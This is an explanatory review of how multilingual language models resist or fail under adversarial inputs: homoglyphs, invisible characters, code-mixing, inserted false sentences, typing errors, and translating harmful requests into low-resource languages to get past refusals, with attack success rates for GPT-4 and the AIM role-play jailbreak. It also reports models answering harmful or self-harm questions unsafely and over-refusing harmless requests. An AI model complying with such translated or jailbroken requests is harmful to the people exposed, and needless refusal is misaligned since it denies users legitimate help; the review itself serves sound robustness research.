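# Adversarial robustness of multilingual language models across languages and scripts

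## What does adversarial robustness mean for a model that reads many languages?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Adversarial robustness is the model's ability to keep behaving as its developers intended when somebody deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied this mostly in English, although the models read and write dozens of languages, and a model that withstands an attack in English may fail against the same attack in Bengali or Swahili. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models with harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Several were weaker outside English, but Meta's Llama-3.3-70B failed most often in English.

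### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can add noise too faint for a person to see. In text, a reader can usually spot even one changed letter, so researchers ask whether the change preserves the meaning. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) identifies the paraphrase as the direct counterpart of image noise. For systems that produce text from text, such as translators, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) proposes that a good adversarial change preserves the meaning of the input but destroys the meaning of the output.

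An adversarial example in text is an input that someone has altered so that a model makes an error, although a human reader still takes it to mean the same thing. For example, misspelling "terrible" in a film review might make a model classify the review as positive instead of negative. Only human readers can really settle whether a change preserves meaning, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. People may call two sentences similar even when they differ by a single decisive word, so *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking them directly, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the meaning was preserved.

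A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. A harmful request stated openly is a plain request, whatever language it is in. But if an attacker translates a plain request only because the model refuses it in English, the change of language serves as the jailbreak.

An adversarial example tests whether a model's answer stays stable under a harmless change of wording, while a jailbreak tests whether its refusal stays stable when the form of the request changes. Failing on an adversarial example means that the model misunderstood the text. A jailbreak, however, is useful to the attacker only if the model understands the request. A model with a poor grasp of a language can therefore do badly on adversarial examples and still look safe against jailbreaks, because its answers are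 incoherent. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts such answers in a separate category, "invalid".

A model can also look safe by refusing everything. To detect this, Neuwinger and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had nearly the same wording. In one of their test sets, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of the harmful requests and refused 45.1% of the harmless ones. The second figure is probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, but a low rate of unsafe answers can still come with many refusals of harmless requests.

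### How developers make a multilingual model

A tokeniser cuts text into the units (tokens) that a model processes. Developers usually build it by finding which strings of characters occur often in a sample of text. A common English word becomes a single token, while a word from a language that is scarce in the sample tends to become several.

During pretraining, the model then processes trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. It predicts missing or following tokens and adjusts its internal numbers after each mistake. It learns each language from whatever text in that language the training data contain, and the amounts are very unequal. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a family of multilingual models that analyse text rather than write it. Of their 6.11 trillion training tokens, 4.12 trillion (67%) are English. Spanish, the second most common language, makes up under 9%, and Irish about 0.01%,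 or one token for roughly every 6,500 in English. The training mix in *TokEval* (2026), a toolkit for comparing tokenisers, contains 266 times as much Russian as Tamil and is meant to mimic the imbalance in most real datasets.

Some developers deliberately train on many more languages than usual. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a Swiss open model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data outside English. The paper estimates that other unusually multilingual models cover about a tenth as many languages, and that most models cover far fewer.

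After pretraining alone, a model will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. The last stage, safety alignment, trains it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers show it sample conversations and reward the answers that people, or other models, judge better. This stage covers far fewer languages than pretraining. Apertus went from 1,811 languages in pretraining to 149 in the training that follows, and those 149 are for conversations of every kind, not only refusals. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that developers designed most alignment methods for English, around large annotated datasets that most languages do not have. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) similarly notes that newer tokenisers handle other languages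 better, but red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix it) remains mostly English.

This is partly because native speakers who will write or check harmful requests are slow and expensive to recruit. A well-aligned model is also likely to refuse to translate harmful training examples. Neuwinger and colleagues ran into this problem and got around it by removing the harmful words, translating the harmless text that remained, and filling in the gaps afterwards.

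According to Deng and colleagues, a model acquires its languages in pretraining, and the later safety training does not properly cover them. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "mismatched generalization" for attacks whose inputs lie outside the safety training but within the model's abilities, such as requests translated into a less common language. On this account, the vulnerable languages are those the model knows well enough to answer in but has not learned to refuse in.

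### Language, script and resource level

When people talk about "non-English" text, they often conflate language, script and resource level. A language is what someone speaks or writes, a script is the writing system used for it, and the resource level is how much text and tooling exists for it. Tajik is closely related to the Persian of Iran, and speakers of the two largely understand each other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Iranian Persian uses Arabic ones. Yoruba uses Latin letters, as English does, and has some 47 million native speakers, yet there is little digital text in it. If a test shows that a model is weak in Yoruba, an unfamiliar alphabet is unlikely to be the cause.

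Researchers usually measure a language's resource level using the classification in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, based on the number of labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a measure of unlabelled text.

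| Class | Name in Joshi and colleagues | Data | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled datasets | Cherokee, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
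| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too few labelled datasets | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Plenty of unlabelled text, fewer labelled datasets than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Class 5 has seven members. Class 0 has 2,191.

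The number of speakers predicts a language's class poorly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Belarusian, with 5.1 million native speakers, in class 3, but Tajik, with 8.4 million, in class 1 and Yoruba in class 2. Script does not predict the class either, since Belarusian and Tajik share one.

The scheme is crude because it counts each dataset as one unit regardless of size, and it dates from 2020, before the current generation of models. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) instead sorts languages by number of speakers and by vitality, meaning how secure a language is, from institutional use to extinction. Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily in pretraining: above 1% was high-resource, 0.1% to 1% medium, and below 0.1% low. By that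 rule, Korean (class 4 in Joshi's scheme) is only medium, and Bengali (class 3) is low. Ivanova rightly complains that the field uses "low-resource" inconsistently, so a study's list of languages is a safer guide than the label.

### Measuring the gap

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, but researchers define success differently. Neuwinger and colleagues count harmful prompts that a model answers with unsafe compliance, as judged by another model. Ivanova mainly reports compliance, which is anything other than a refusal. These definitions can give different results. For harmful requests in Belarusian to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, she reports a compliance rate of 24% and an attack success rate of 16%. In work on adversarial examples, attack success rate often means the share of inputs for which the attack can find at least one alteration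 that fools the model.

The gap between a language and English is the attack success rate in that language minus the rate in English, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model is less robust in that language than in English. The gap can be negative, as it was for Llama.

Many studies report a ratio ("three times as likely") instead of a difference, and this choice can change which model looks worse. In one of the test sets of Neuwinger and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4-31B went from 0.8% on the English originals to an average of 3.2% on the translated versions, while the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model went from 4.3% to 10.5%. Gemma has the larger ratio (4.0 against 2.4), but Apertus has the larger difference (6.2 points against 2.4).

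The difference is more useful for most purposes because it measures how many more requests get through. The ratio is also unstable when the English rate is close to zero. Gemma's 0.8% is about four of the 500 English prompts. One more would lower its ratio to roughly 3 and one fewer would raise it above 5, but either would shift the difference by only 0.2 percentage points. The ratio is undefined when the English rate is exactly zero, as it was for the open model Olmo-3.1-32B on the other test set (0.0% in English, 13.7% in translation). Neither figure perfectly isolates the effect of language here, because the translated prompts also had new words in the slots that make them harmful.

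### The speaker and the attacker

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and to whom. Deng and colleagues distinguished two threat models for multilingual systems, which they called unintentional and intentional.

In the unintentional case, people use a model in their own language, without trying to attack it, and get weaker protection than an English speaker would. That study opens with a question about self-harm, where the person at risk is the one asking. ChatGPT handled the question safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer unsafely in Thai and Swahili. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa, where GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The same model almost never complied with the harmful requests that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, but refusing such requests does little to protect somebody who asks an innocent question and gets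 a dangerous answer.

In the intentional case, an attacker who may speak only English has a translation tool and can pick whichever language works, so the relevant measure is the highest attack success rate in any language. For speakers as a group, the relevant measure is the average across languages, ideally weighted by how many people speak each one, though studies rarely weight it this way.

The 2023 results of Deng and colleagues for GPT-4 show how far apart these measures can be. The study used 315 harmful prompts that native speakers had translated into nine languages. In English, three prompts (0.95%) drew unsafe answers. The average across the other nine languages was 5.96%, or about 19 prompts, and in Bengali, the weakest language, it was 40 prompts (12.7%). An attacker who could try every prompt in every language would have succeeded with 86 of them (27.30%), because different prompts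 drew unsafe answers in different languages. All of these were plain requests without a jailbreak. In the study's "intentional" condition, the researchers also attached a ready-made English jailbreak, so the study's labels confuse the attacker's purpose with the attacker's method.

These rates reflect the models of their time. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that translating a request in a single message did not jailbreak the commercial models they tested. The arithmetic still holds, and it makes repairs harder than they look. If OpenAI had reduced the Bengali rate to the English rate and changed nothing else, the average would have dropped from 5.96% to about 4.7%, and the maximum only to 11.43%, the rate in Javanese. Adding a language to a test can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a study of 60 languages will tend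 to report a higher maximum than a study of ten, even when the models are equally safe.

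## How do small changes to a text mislead multilingual models in different scripts?

An attacker can change individual characters in a text, for instance by misspelling "terrible" in a film review. They can also replace whole words, for instance with their translations, or add a sentence. The script partly determines how easily such changes cause a classifier, a translation system or a question-answering system to make errors.

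### Look-alike and invisible characters

Computers store each character as a number. Unicode, the standard nearly all software uses for this, gives the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" different numbers, although most fonts draw them identically. Characters that look alike but have different numbers are called homoglyphs. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that swapping in similar-looking characters substantially lowered the performance of language systems of the time, but affected human readers only mildly or not at all.

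A simplified tokeniser shows how changing one letter can mislead a model. Suppose the tokeniser's vocabulary contains "terrible", "terr", "ble" and the single letters of several alphabets, and that it works from the left, always taking the longest match. It turns the word "terrible" in a review into one token, which the model has processed many thousands of times in training. If the "i" is replaced with the identical-looking Ukrainian letter "і", the tokeniser can't match the whole word and outputs three tokens: "terr", "і" and "ble". "Terr" also begins "territory" and "terrace", "ble" ends hundreds of adjectives, and "і" mostly occurs in Ukrainian text. If the vocabulary had no Ukrainian letters, many tokenisers would replace the entire word with a marker for unknown text, and the model would have to judge the review without that word. Tokenisers that work on bytes (the units in which computers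 store characters) never need such a marker, but they still produce an unusual sequence.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied homoglyphs and three other changes that a reader cannot see: invisible characters such as the zero-width space; control characters that make letters appear in a different order from the stored one; and backspaces that hide a letter on screen but leave it in the stored text. They attacked eight models, three of them commercial, with up to five changes per text in the main experiments. A search program tried many placements and kept the most damaging, using only the models' outputs.

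In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With five changes to the text, an attacker could force a chosen answer in up to 80.0% of cases. Without changes, the figure would be about 33%, because one of the three possible target answers is the correct one. Three of the four techniques cut the performance of IBM's toxic comment classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it or on the models that labelled names or emotions, probably because their tokenisers discard those characters.

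These attacks still work. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that invisible characters and homoglyphs survive delivery by text message and display normally on both Android phones and iPhones. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested homoglyphs on a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, an older model pretrained on English. The detector caught every unaltered text. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection. Replacing either 20% or 30% let 41% escape.

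Current chatbots handle homoglyphs, or look-alike characters, better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models usually recognize homoglyphs and read them as the original characters, but most failed to identify one look-alike of the digit 7. The researchers asked the models about candidate characters and picked ones the models could not identify, so the result shows that gaps exist but not how common they are.

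Most of this evidence concerns English, and some scripts have more homoglyphs than others. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek share many letter shapes, so an attacker has many substitutes to choose from in English, Russian or Greek, while Tamil has fewer close lookalikes. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, notes that character substitution can be applied to any Unicode text, and it edits 15% of the words in every language. But readers are more likely to notice the swaps in scripts with few close lookalikes.

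Defences also depend on the script. The most general one Boucher and colleagues tried turns the text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. This stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and backspace attacks on their English-French translator and most of the homoglyph attacks, but it lowered the translation score on clean text by 6.2%. Their other suggestions need less computation but are harder to apply outside English. They propose deleting invisible characters, which they say generally concern formatting. In Persian, however, an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner is part of standard spelling, and in several Indian scripts it affects how consonants combine. They also propose replacing each rare homoglyph with the common character it resembles. But the Cyrillic "а" is rare in English and common in Russian, so a filter that replaced it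 everywhere would damage Russian texts.

A more radical option is a model that reads text as images instead of using an ordinary tokeniser. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) compared such a model with a conventional one on unaltered sentences in several languages. Moving from English to Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Hindi worsened the pixel model's predictions far less than the conventional model's, but the pixel model did worse in other languages with Latin letters. Because the sentences were unaltered, the comparison measures how well the models handle unfamiliar scripts and gives only indirect evidence about attacks.

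### Spelling changes in Chinese, Arabic and Hindi

A misspelt English word is usually not a real word, and readers correct it easily. In Chinese, a wrong character is usually still a real character with its own meaning. An attacker can choose one of similar shape, such as 末 ("end") for 未 ("not yet"), or one with the same sound, such as 再 ("again") for 在 ("at"), both pronounced *zài*. Chinese readers are used to same-sound mistakes because most people type by sound and sometimes pick the wrong character from the list. With either substitution, the tokeniser can output a common token, so only the context shows that anything is wrong.

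Several Arabic letters differ only in their dots, such as ب (*b*), ت (*t*) and ث (*th*), so changing the dots can turn one real word into another. Short vowels are written as marks above or below the letters, and writers normally leave them out. The unmarked word كتب can mean "he wrote" or "books". Adding the right marks makes the text clearer to a person but gives the model a sequence of characters that is rare in ordinary writing.

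In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, most vowels that follow a consonant are written as signs attached to it, and Unicode stores each sign as a separate character. Changing one sign turns दिन (*din*, "day") into दीन (*dīn*, "poor"). Unicode can also encode some letters in two ways. The consonant क़ (*q*) can be a single character or क followed by a separate dot, and the two look the same on screen. Unless the software first converts them to a common form, the model can receive them as different tokens.

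Many Hindi speakers write Hindi in Latin letters online, with no standard spelling, so the word for "yes" can appear as "haan", "haa" or "ha". *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this variation in posts that mix Hindi and English. The attack finds the words that most affect a classifier's decision and respells them by sound, for example "movie" as "moovee". This reduced the accuracy of Google's BERT model at judging the posts' sentiment from 67.87% to 37.93%. The attack changed 47% of the words, which is a large alteration, although readers of such posts are used to erratic spelling.

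As a remedy, researchers trained BERT on the sound of words as well as their spelling. They used Soundex, an algorithm that keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and converts the remaining consonants to digits. It gives "acha", "achha" and "acchha", all spellings of a word meaning "okay", the same code, A200. They placed each word's code next to the word in a corpus of about 33,000 Hindi-English sentences, hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in. When they attacked the resulting classifier directly, its accuracy fell only from 70.36% to 62.5%.

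Most of that gain seems to have come from the sound codes rather than from extra training on Hindi-English text, because a control model with such training but no codes fell from 68.64% to 41.16%. The remedy was less effective for RoBERTa, which still fell from 66.01% to 51.35%. The test also suited the remedy, because the attack replaced letters with others of similar sound, and Soundex is designed to ignore such differences. Soundex also ignores digits, so it gives "W8" a different code from "wait", and an attacker who knew about the codes could look for more spellings like that. It also cannot encode words in Bengali script, which Mamta and colleagues encountered in their Bengali-English data.

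### Words borrowed from other languages

People who speak several languages often mix them within a sentence. Attackers can use such mixing to get past refusals, but Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, used it to cause errors in encoders, models that analyse text but do not write it. They tested the encoders on XNLI, which contains the sentence-pair task described above in fifteen languages. The most robust was the larger version of XLM-R, which was pretrained on about 100 languages.

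The attack started with a pair of English sentences and their translations. A program matched the corresponding phrases, replaced some of the English ones with their translations, and kept the combinations that pushed the model's output furthest from the right answer. XLM-R's accuracy fell from 79.85% to 8.18%, far below the 33% expected from guessing.

Accuracy was still 75.04% when the researchers chose the replacements at random, so mixing languages did fairly little harm by itself. Most of the damage came from searching for the worst mixture. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of random mixing, because the 79.85% is an average over fifteen languages and the mixed sentences started out in English, where such models usually do better.

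It is debatable whether the worst mixtures count as adversarial examples. One combines English with Russian, Swahili and Chinese, and very few people could confirm that its meaning is unchanged. Mixtures of two languages are more realistic but less damaging. The smaller version of XLM-R scored 3.53% when the attack could use all the languages, but 38.54% when it could use only English and Swahili. More languages give the attacker more candidates to try, as they do for someone translating harmful requests. In a simpler, word-by-word version of the attack, expanding the set from 13 languages to 31 reduced the larger model's accuracy from 28.28% to 8.76%.

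Tan and Joty also tested the effect of script separately from that of language, which few studies do. They mixed English with Hindi, written first in Devanagari and then in Latin letters. The larger XLM-R scored 61.35% with Devanagari and 41.97% with romanised Hindi, and the other three models also did worse with Latin letters. These results suggest that non-Latin scripts are not the main source of fragility. The lack of a standard spelling for romanised Hindi is a more plausible explanation for the lower scores.

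Their defence was adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. Running the full attack on every training example would have taken a lot of computation, so they mixed phrases from two randomly chosen languages into each example and repeated this nine times. The smaller XLM-R then scored 50.21% on the old adversarial sentences, up from 3.53%, and its accuracy on clean text rose from 74.06% to 77.10%. But it scored only 12.63% when they ran a new search against the retrained model, so the 50.21% is a poor guide to how it would fare against an active attacker. Training on ordinary translations, with no mixing, was less effective, giving 29.44% on the old sentences and 7.04% under a new search. The benefit of adversarial training partly carried over to Filipino, which the task training had not included (49.14% against 36.96%).

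### An extra sentence

An attacker can also mislead a model by adding text to a passage without changing the original words. In *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) tested a question-answering system built on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on many languages. The system had to find the answer to a question in a passage, which could be in a different language from the question. They turned each question into a statement with a false answer and inserted it in the passage. In one case, a German question about a Spanish passage asked for an example of a language for writing macros (small programs) in a text editor. After they inserted an English sentence that named RCA Records as the example, the system answered "RCA Records".

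The F1 score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's average score over all pairings of seven languages was 52.1 before the attack. The most effective type of statement, which kept the question's wording and changed only the answer, reduced the average to 29.5 when written in Chinese, 23.2 in German and 17.2 in English.

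Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the model favours English, the language of its question-answering training, and then languages similar to English. This is plausible, but they wrote all the statements in English and translated them by machine, so the Chinese ones may also have been less convincing. The attack was strongest, at 7.5, when the statement and question were in the same language. Such a statement repeats most of the question's words, and the model seems to have relied more on matching words than on the passage's meaning. Tan and Joty suspected the same weakness in XLM-R.

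Multilingual training did not make BERT more robust in English. With everything in English, multilingual BERT scored higher than the English-only BERT before the attack (80.4 versus 69.2) but fell to 11.8 under it, while the English-only model fell to 29.2. The researchers also trained a version on machine translations of the English training data. Its score without an attack rose to 58.3, but English statements still reduced it to 16.1. They report that Chinese statements became much more effective against this version, but that finding is doubtful because two of the paper's tables list the relevant score under different languages.

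Adding false statements to the translated training data worked much better. The score under attack rose to between 54.1 and 56.9, with almost no loss on clean passages. However, the same rules produced both the training and test statements, so a new search might have found weaknesses again, as it did for Tan and Joty. Two English speakers who hadn't seen the question detected the false sentences, or noticed that there were none, in 95% of cases. Nobody repeated this check in the other languages.

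### Typing errors in newer models

BERT and XLM-R are small by today's standards. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 newer open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Their program imitates typing mistakes, for example by replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard for that language. The tasks covered sentence pairs, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation. The table shows what share of its score on clean text each family lost, on average, with about one typing error for every ten words.

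| Language | Script | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | Latin | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | Latin | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | Greek | −0.2% (a gain) | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

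The older pattern holds only in part. Newer models still lose accuracy when a text contains small errors, and Hindi does worse than English, French and German in all three model families. But the paper overstates its case in calling English consistently the most robust, since Qwen lost less accuracy in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English. Script doesn't fully explain the differences. Greek held up about as well as German, while Russian, which has plenty of training text, had the largest losses in two of the three families. Results from a harder mathematics test, given only to Qwen models, fit the expected pattern better. English, German and French were more stable than Russian, and Bengali tended to drop the most.

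Small differences in the table mean little. Gemma's English score, for example, rose after the researchers added errors, presumably by chance. The percentages also exaggerate losses in languages where a model was already weak. Qwen lost nearly the same number of points in English (3.5, from 62.3 to 58.8) as in Hindi (4.1, from 41.0 to 36.9), but its percentage loss in Hindi was almost twice as large. OLMo's low figure for Bengali also reflects a weak starting point, since its clean score was only 20.3 and could not fall much further.

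The tasks also differed between languages. The main mathematics test has no Greek version, and the sentence-pair test has no Bengali version. Typing errors hurt performance a lot in mathematics but little in the sentence-pair task, so the mix of tasks probably makes models look more robust in Greek and less robust in Bengali than they are.

Larger models were more robust in the Gemma family, where the average loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. Qwen showed no such trend (5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%). The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so extrapolating to much bigger commercial models would be risky. The errors were also random, and a model that tolerates random typing errors could still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. XLM-R, for example, withstood random mixing of languages fairly well, but its performance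 collapsed when an attacker chose the mixture.

### Why one edit is not the same size in every script

An edit budget is the number of changes an attacker may make to a text. A budget of five edits can have different effects in different languages, because the effect of each edit depends on how much of a word one character represents. For example, "hospital" has eight letters in English, while the Chinese word, 医院, has two characters, so replacing one character changes an eighth of the English word but half of the Chinese one.

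| Language | Word | Characters | Share of the word that one edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Krankenhaus | 11 | 9% |
| English | hospital | 8 | 13% |
| Hindi | अस्पताल | 7 stored, 4 visible units | 14% or 25% |
| Arabic | مستشفى | 6 | 17% |
| Korean | 병원 | 2 | 50% |
| Chinese | 医院 | 2 | 50% |

A German reader will still recognise "Krankenhaus" ("hospital") with one wrong letter, but changing the second character of the Chinese word for hospital, 医院, from 院 to 学 turns it into 医学, "medical science". A model that then gives a different answer has not necessarily made a mistake, because the meaning of the text has changed. If a study allows the same number of character changes in both languages and counts every changed answer as a successful attack, it will make the model look more fragile in Chinese than it is.

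Setting the budget as a percentage of characters does not solve this, since no edit can change less than half of a two-character word. Counting words, as Zhao and colleagues did, is fairer, but German often writes as one word what English writes as two or three, so a German text has fewer words and receives fewer errors. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program must first decide where each word ends. The study left Chinese out because its typing errors arise differently, when someone mistypes the sound or picks the wrong character. Counting tokens would be no better, because tokenisers cut some scripts into many more pieces than others.

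Even within one set of languages, altering the same share of words can have very different effects depending on the kind of error. The study compared its keyboard-based errors with errors that ignored the keyboard layout in English, German, French and Hindi. With 70% of words altered, one Gemma model scored 38.8 in mathematics with keyboard-based errors and 12.0 with the other kind. The researchers suggest that realistic errors do less harm because similar ones already occur in the training data. If they are right, the same typing error could do more harm in a language with little informal text online, even one with the same script and word length as English.

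A better way to make the amount of change comparable across languages is to ask native speakers of each language whether the altered text still means the same, and to compare models only on changes that speakers accept at similar rates. Zhao and colleagues asked speakers a related question, whether the errors looked natural. English speakers accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 sentences with keyboard-based errors, but Arabic speakers accepted only 6.0, slightly fewer than they accepted with random errors. The performance losses in Arabic in the study may therefore partly reflect mistakes that Arabic speakers would not make.

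## Does translating a harmful request get it past a model's refusals?

In 2023, translating a harmful request often got it past a model's refusals. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench, a public dataset, into 12 languages, sent GPT-4 each translation with nothing added, and translated its answers back into English.

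People then sorted the answers into three groups. A "bypass" engaged with the request, a "reject" refused it, and an "unclear" answer was nonsense or neither refused nor offered anything harmful. The attack success rate is the share of bypasses, so an answer that engages with the request counts as a success even if it would be of little help to an attacker.

| Language | Resource level in the study | Bypass | Reject | Unclear |
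|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | Low | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Bengali | Medium | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Thai | Medium | 10.38% | 85.96% | 3.66% |
| Hebrew | Medium | 7.12% | 91.92% | 0.96% |
| Hindi | High | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% |
| Arabic | High | 3.65% | 93.85% | 2.50% |
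| Chinese | High | 2.69% | 95.96% | 1.35% |
| Ukrainian | Medium | 2.31% | 95.96% | 1.73% |
| English | (original) | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Italian | High | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |

GPT-4 engaged with five of the 520 requests in English and 276 in Zulu. The four languages in which it engaged most often are all low-resource, but all four use Latin letters, at least in the form Google Translate produces, so an unfamiliar script can't explain their results. Resource level is a weaker predictor among the other languages. GPT-4 engaged with nearly three times as many requests in Hindi, which the study classes as high-resource, as in Ukrainian, which it classes as mid-resource.

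About two thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. It repeated phrases, wrote nonsense, or identified the language and translated the request into English. Sometimes it explained a sensitive word, such as "virus", without doing what the request asked, or misread the request, taking a computer script for a theatre script. It almost never refused in Hmong. Without the unclear answers, the bypass rate is 86% in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani, which moves Hmong from third place to first. A model with better Hmong might give harmful answers to the requests that GPT-4 answered unclearly, or it might recognise those requests and refuse them.

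An attacker can also try several languages. At least one of the four low-resource languages worked for 79.04% of the requests, or 411 of them. We can compare this with what would happen if success in one language were unrelated to success in another. The chance that all four attempts fail would then be the product of the four failure rates:

0.4692 × 0.5692 × 0.7115 × 0.8404 ≈ 0.160

If each language succeeded independently of the others, at least one would succeed for about 84% of requests, or 437. The actual number was 411, so the languages tended somewhat to succeed on the same requests, presumably because GPT-4 is less likely to refuse some of them in any language. This overlap is small. If the other three languages had worked only where Zulu did, the combined rate would have been Zulu's own 53.08%. The overlap is larger among the four mid-resource languages, where the same calculation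 gives 29.5% and the actual combined rate was 21.92%.

Translation was also easy. Google charged two cents per 1,000 characters and covered 77 low-resource languages, and the attacker did not need to know how GPT-4 worked. AIM, a popular English role-play jailbreak of the time, succeeded with 55.77% of the requests, slightly more than translation into Zulu alone. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

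### Accidental and deliberate misuse

Yong and colleagues used machine translation throughout, so bad translations may have caused some of the unclear answers. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by using native speakers. Their test set, MultiJail, appeared at about the same time and covers three languages at each resource level: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low).

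Both studies tested GPT-4 in Bengali and found similar success rates for harmful requests, 13.27% on AdvBench and 12.7% on MultiJail. Yong and colleagues probably found much higher rates in other languages because those languages have even less data. They class Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource.

When Deng and colleagues tested for accidental misuse, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to an average of 10.19% of plain non-English requests, compared with 5.96% for GPT-4. They estimated that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to come across harmful content by accident, and proposed extra multilingual safety training as a remedy.

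To simulate deliberate misuse, the researchers added AIM, a known jailbreak text, to the same prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the languages available to the attacker.

| Model and method | High-resource languages only | All languages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain | 10.79% | 44.76% |
| GPT-4, plain | 5.71% | 27.30% |
| ChatGPT, with jailbreak | 94.29% | 99.37% |
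| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 60.00% | 79.05% |

The jailbreak did more for the attacker than the choice of language. Against GPT-4 in the high-resource languages, it raised the rate from 5.71% to 60.00%. Opening up all the other languages then added 19 points. On the other hand, translation still helped after the jailbreak had done its work, so the two weaknesses are partly separate. (The 79.05% has nothing to do with the 79.04% that Yong and colleagues reported, which involved no jailbreak.)

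### Plain translation against newer models

Marx and Dunaiski tested plain translation on seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. The models came out between May 2024 and spring 2025, so they were one to two years old when the study appeared in May 2026.

The languages were Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The researchers translated the MultiJail prompts with Google Translate, translated them back, and compared the results with the originals on three automatic measures. They kept only the 47 prompts that scored at least one standard deviation above the average for their language on all three. This removed most of the garbled requests, but the remaining prompts may well be shorter and simpler than the average harmful request.

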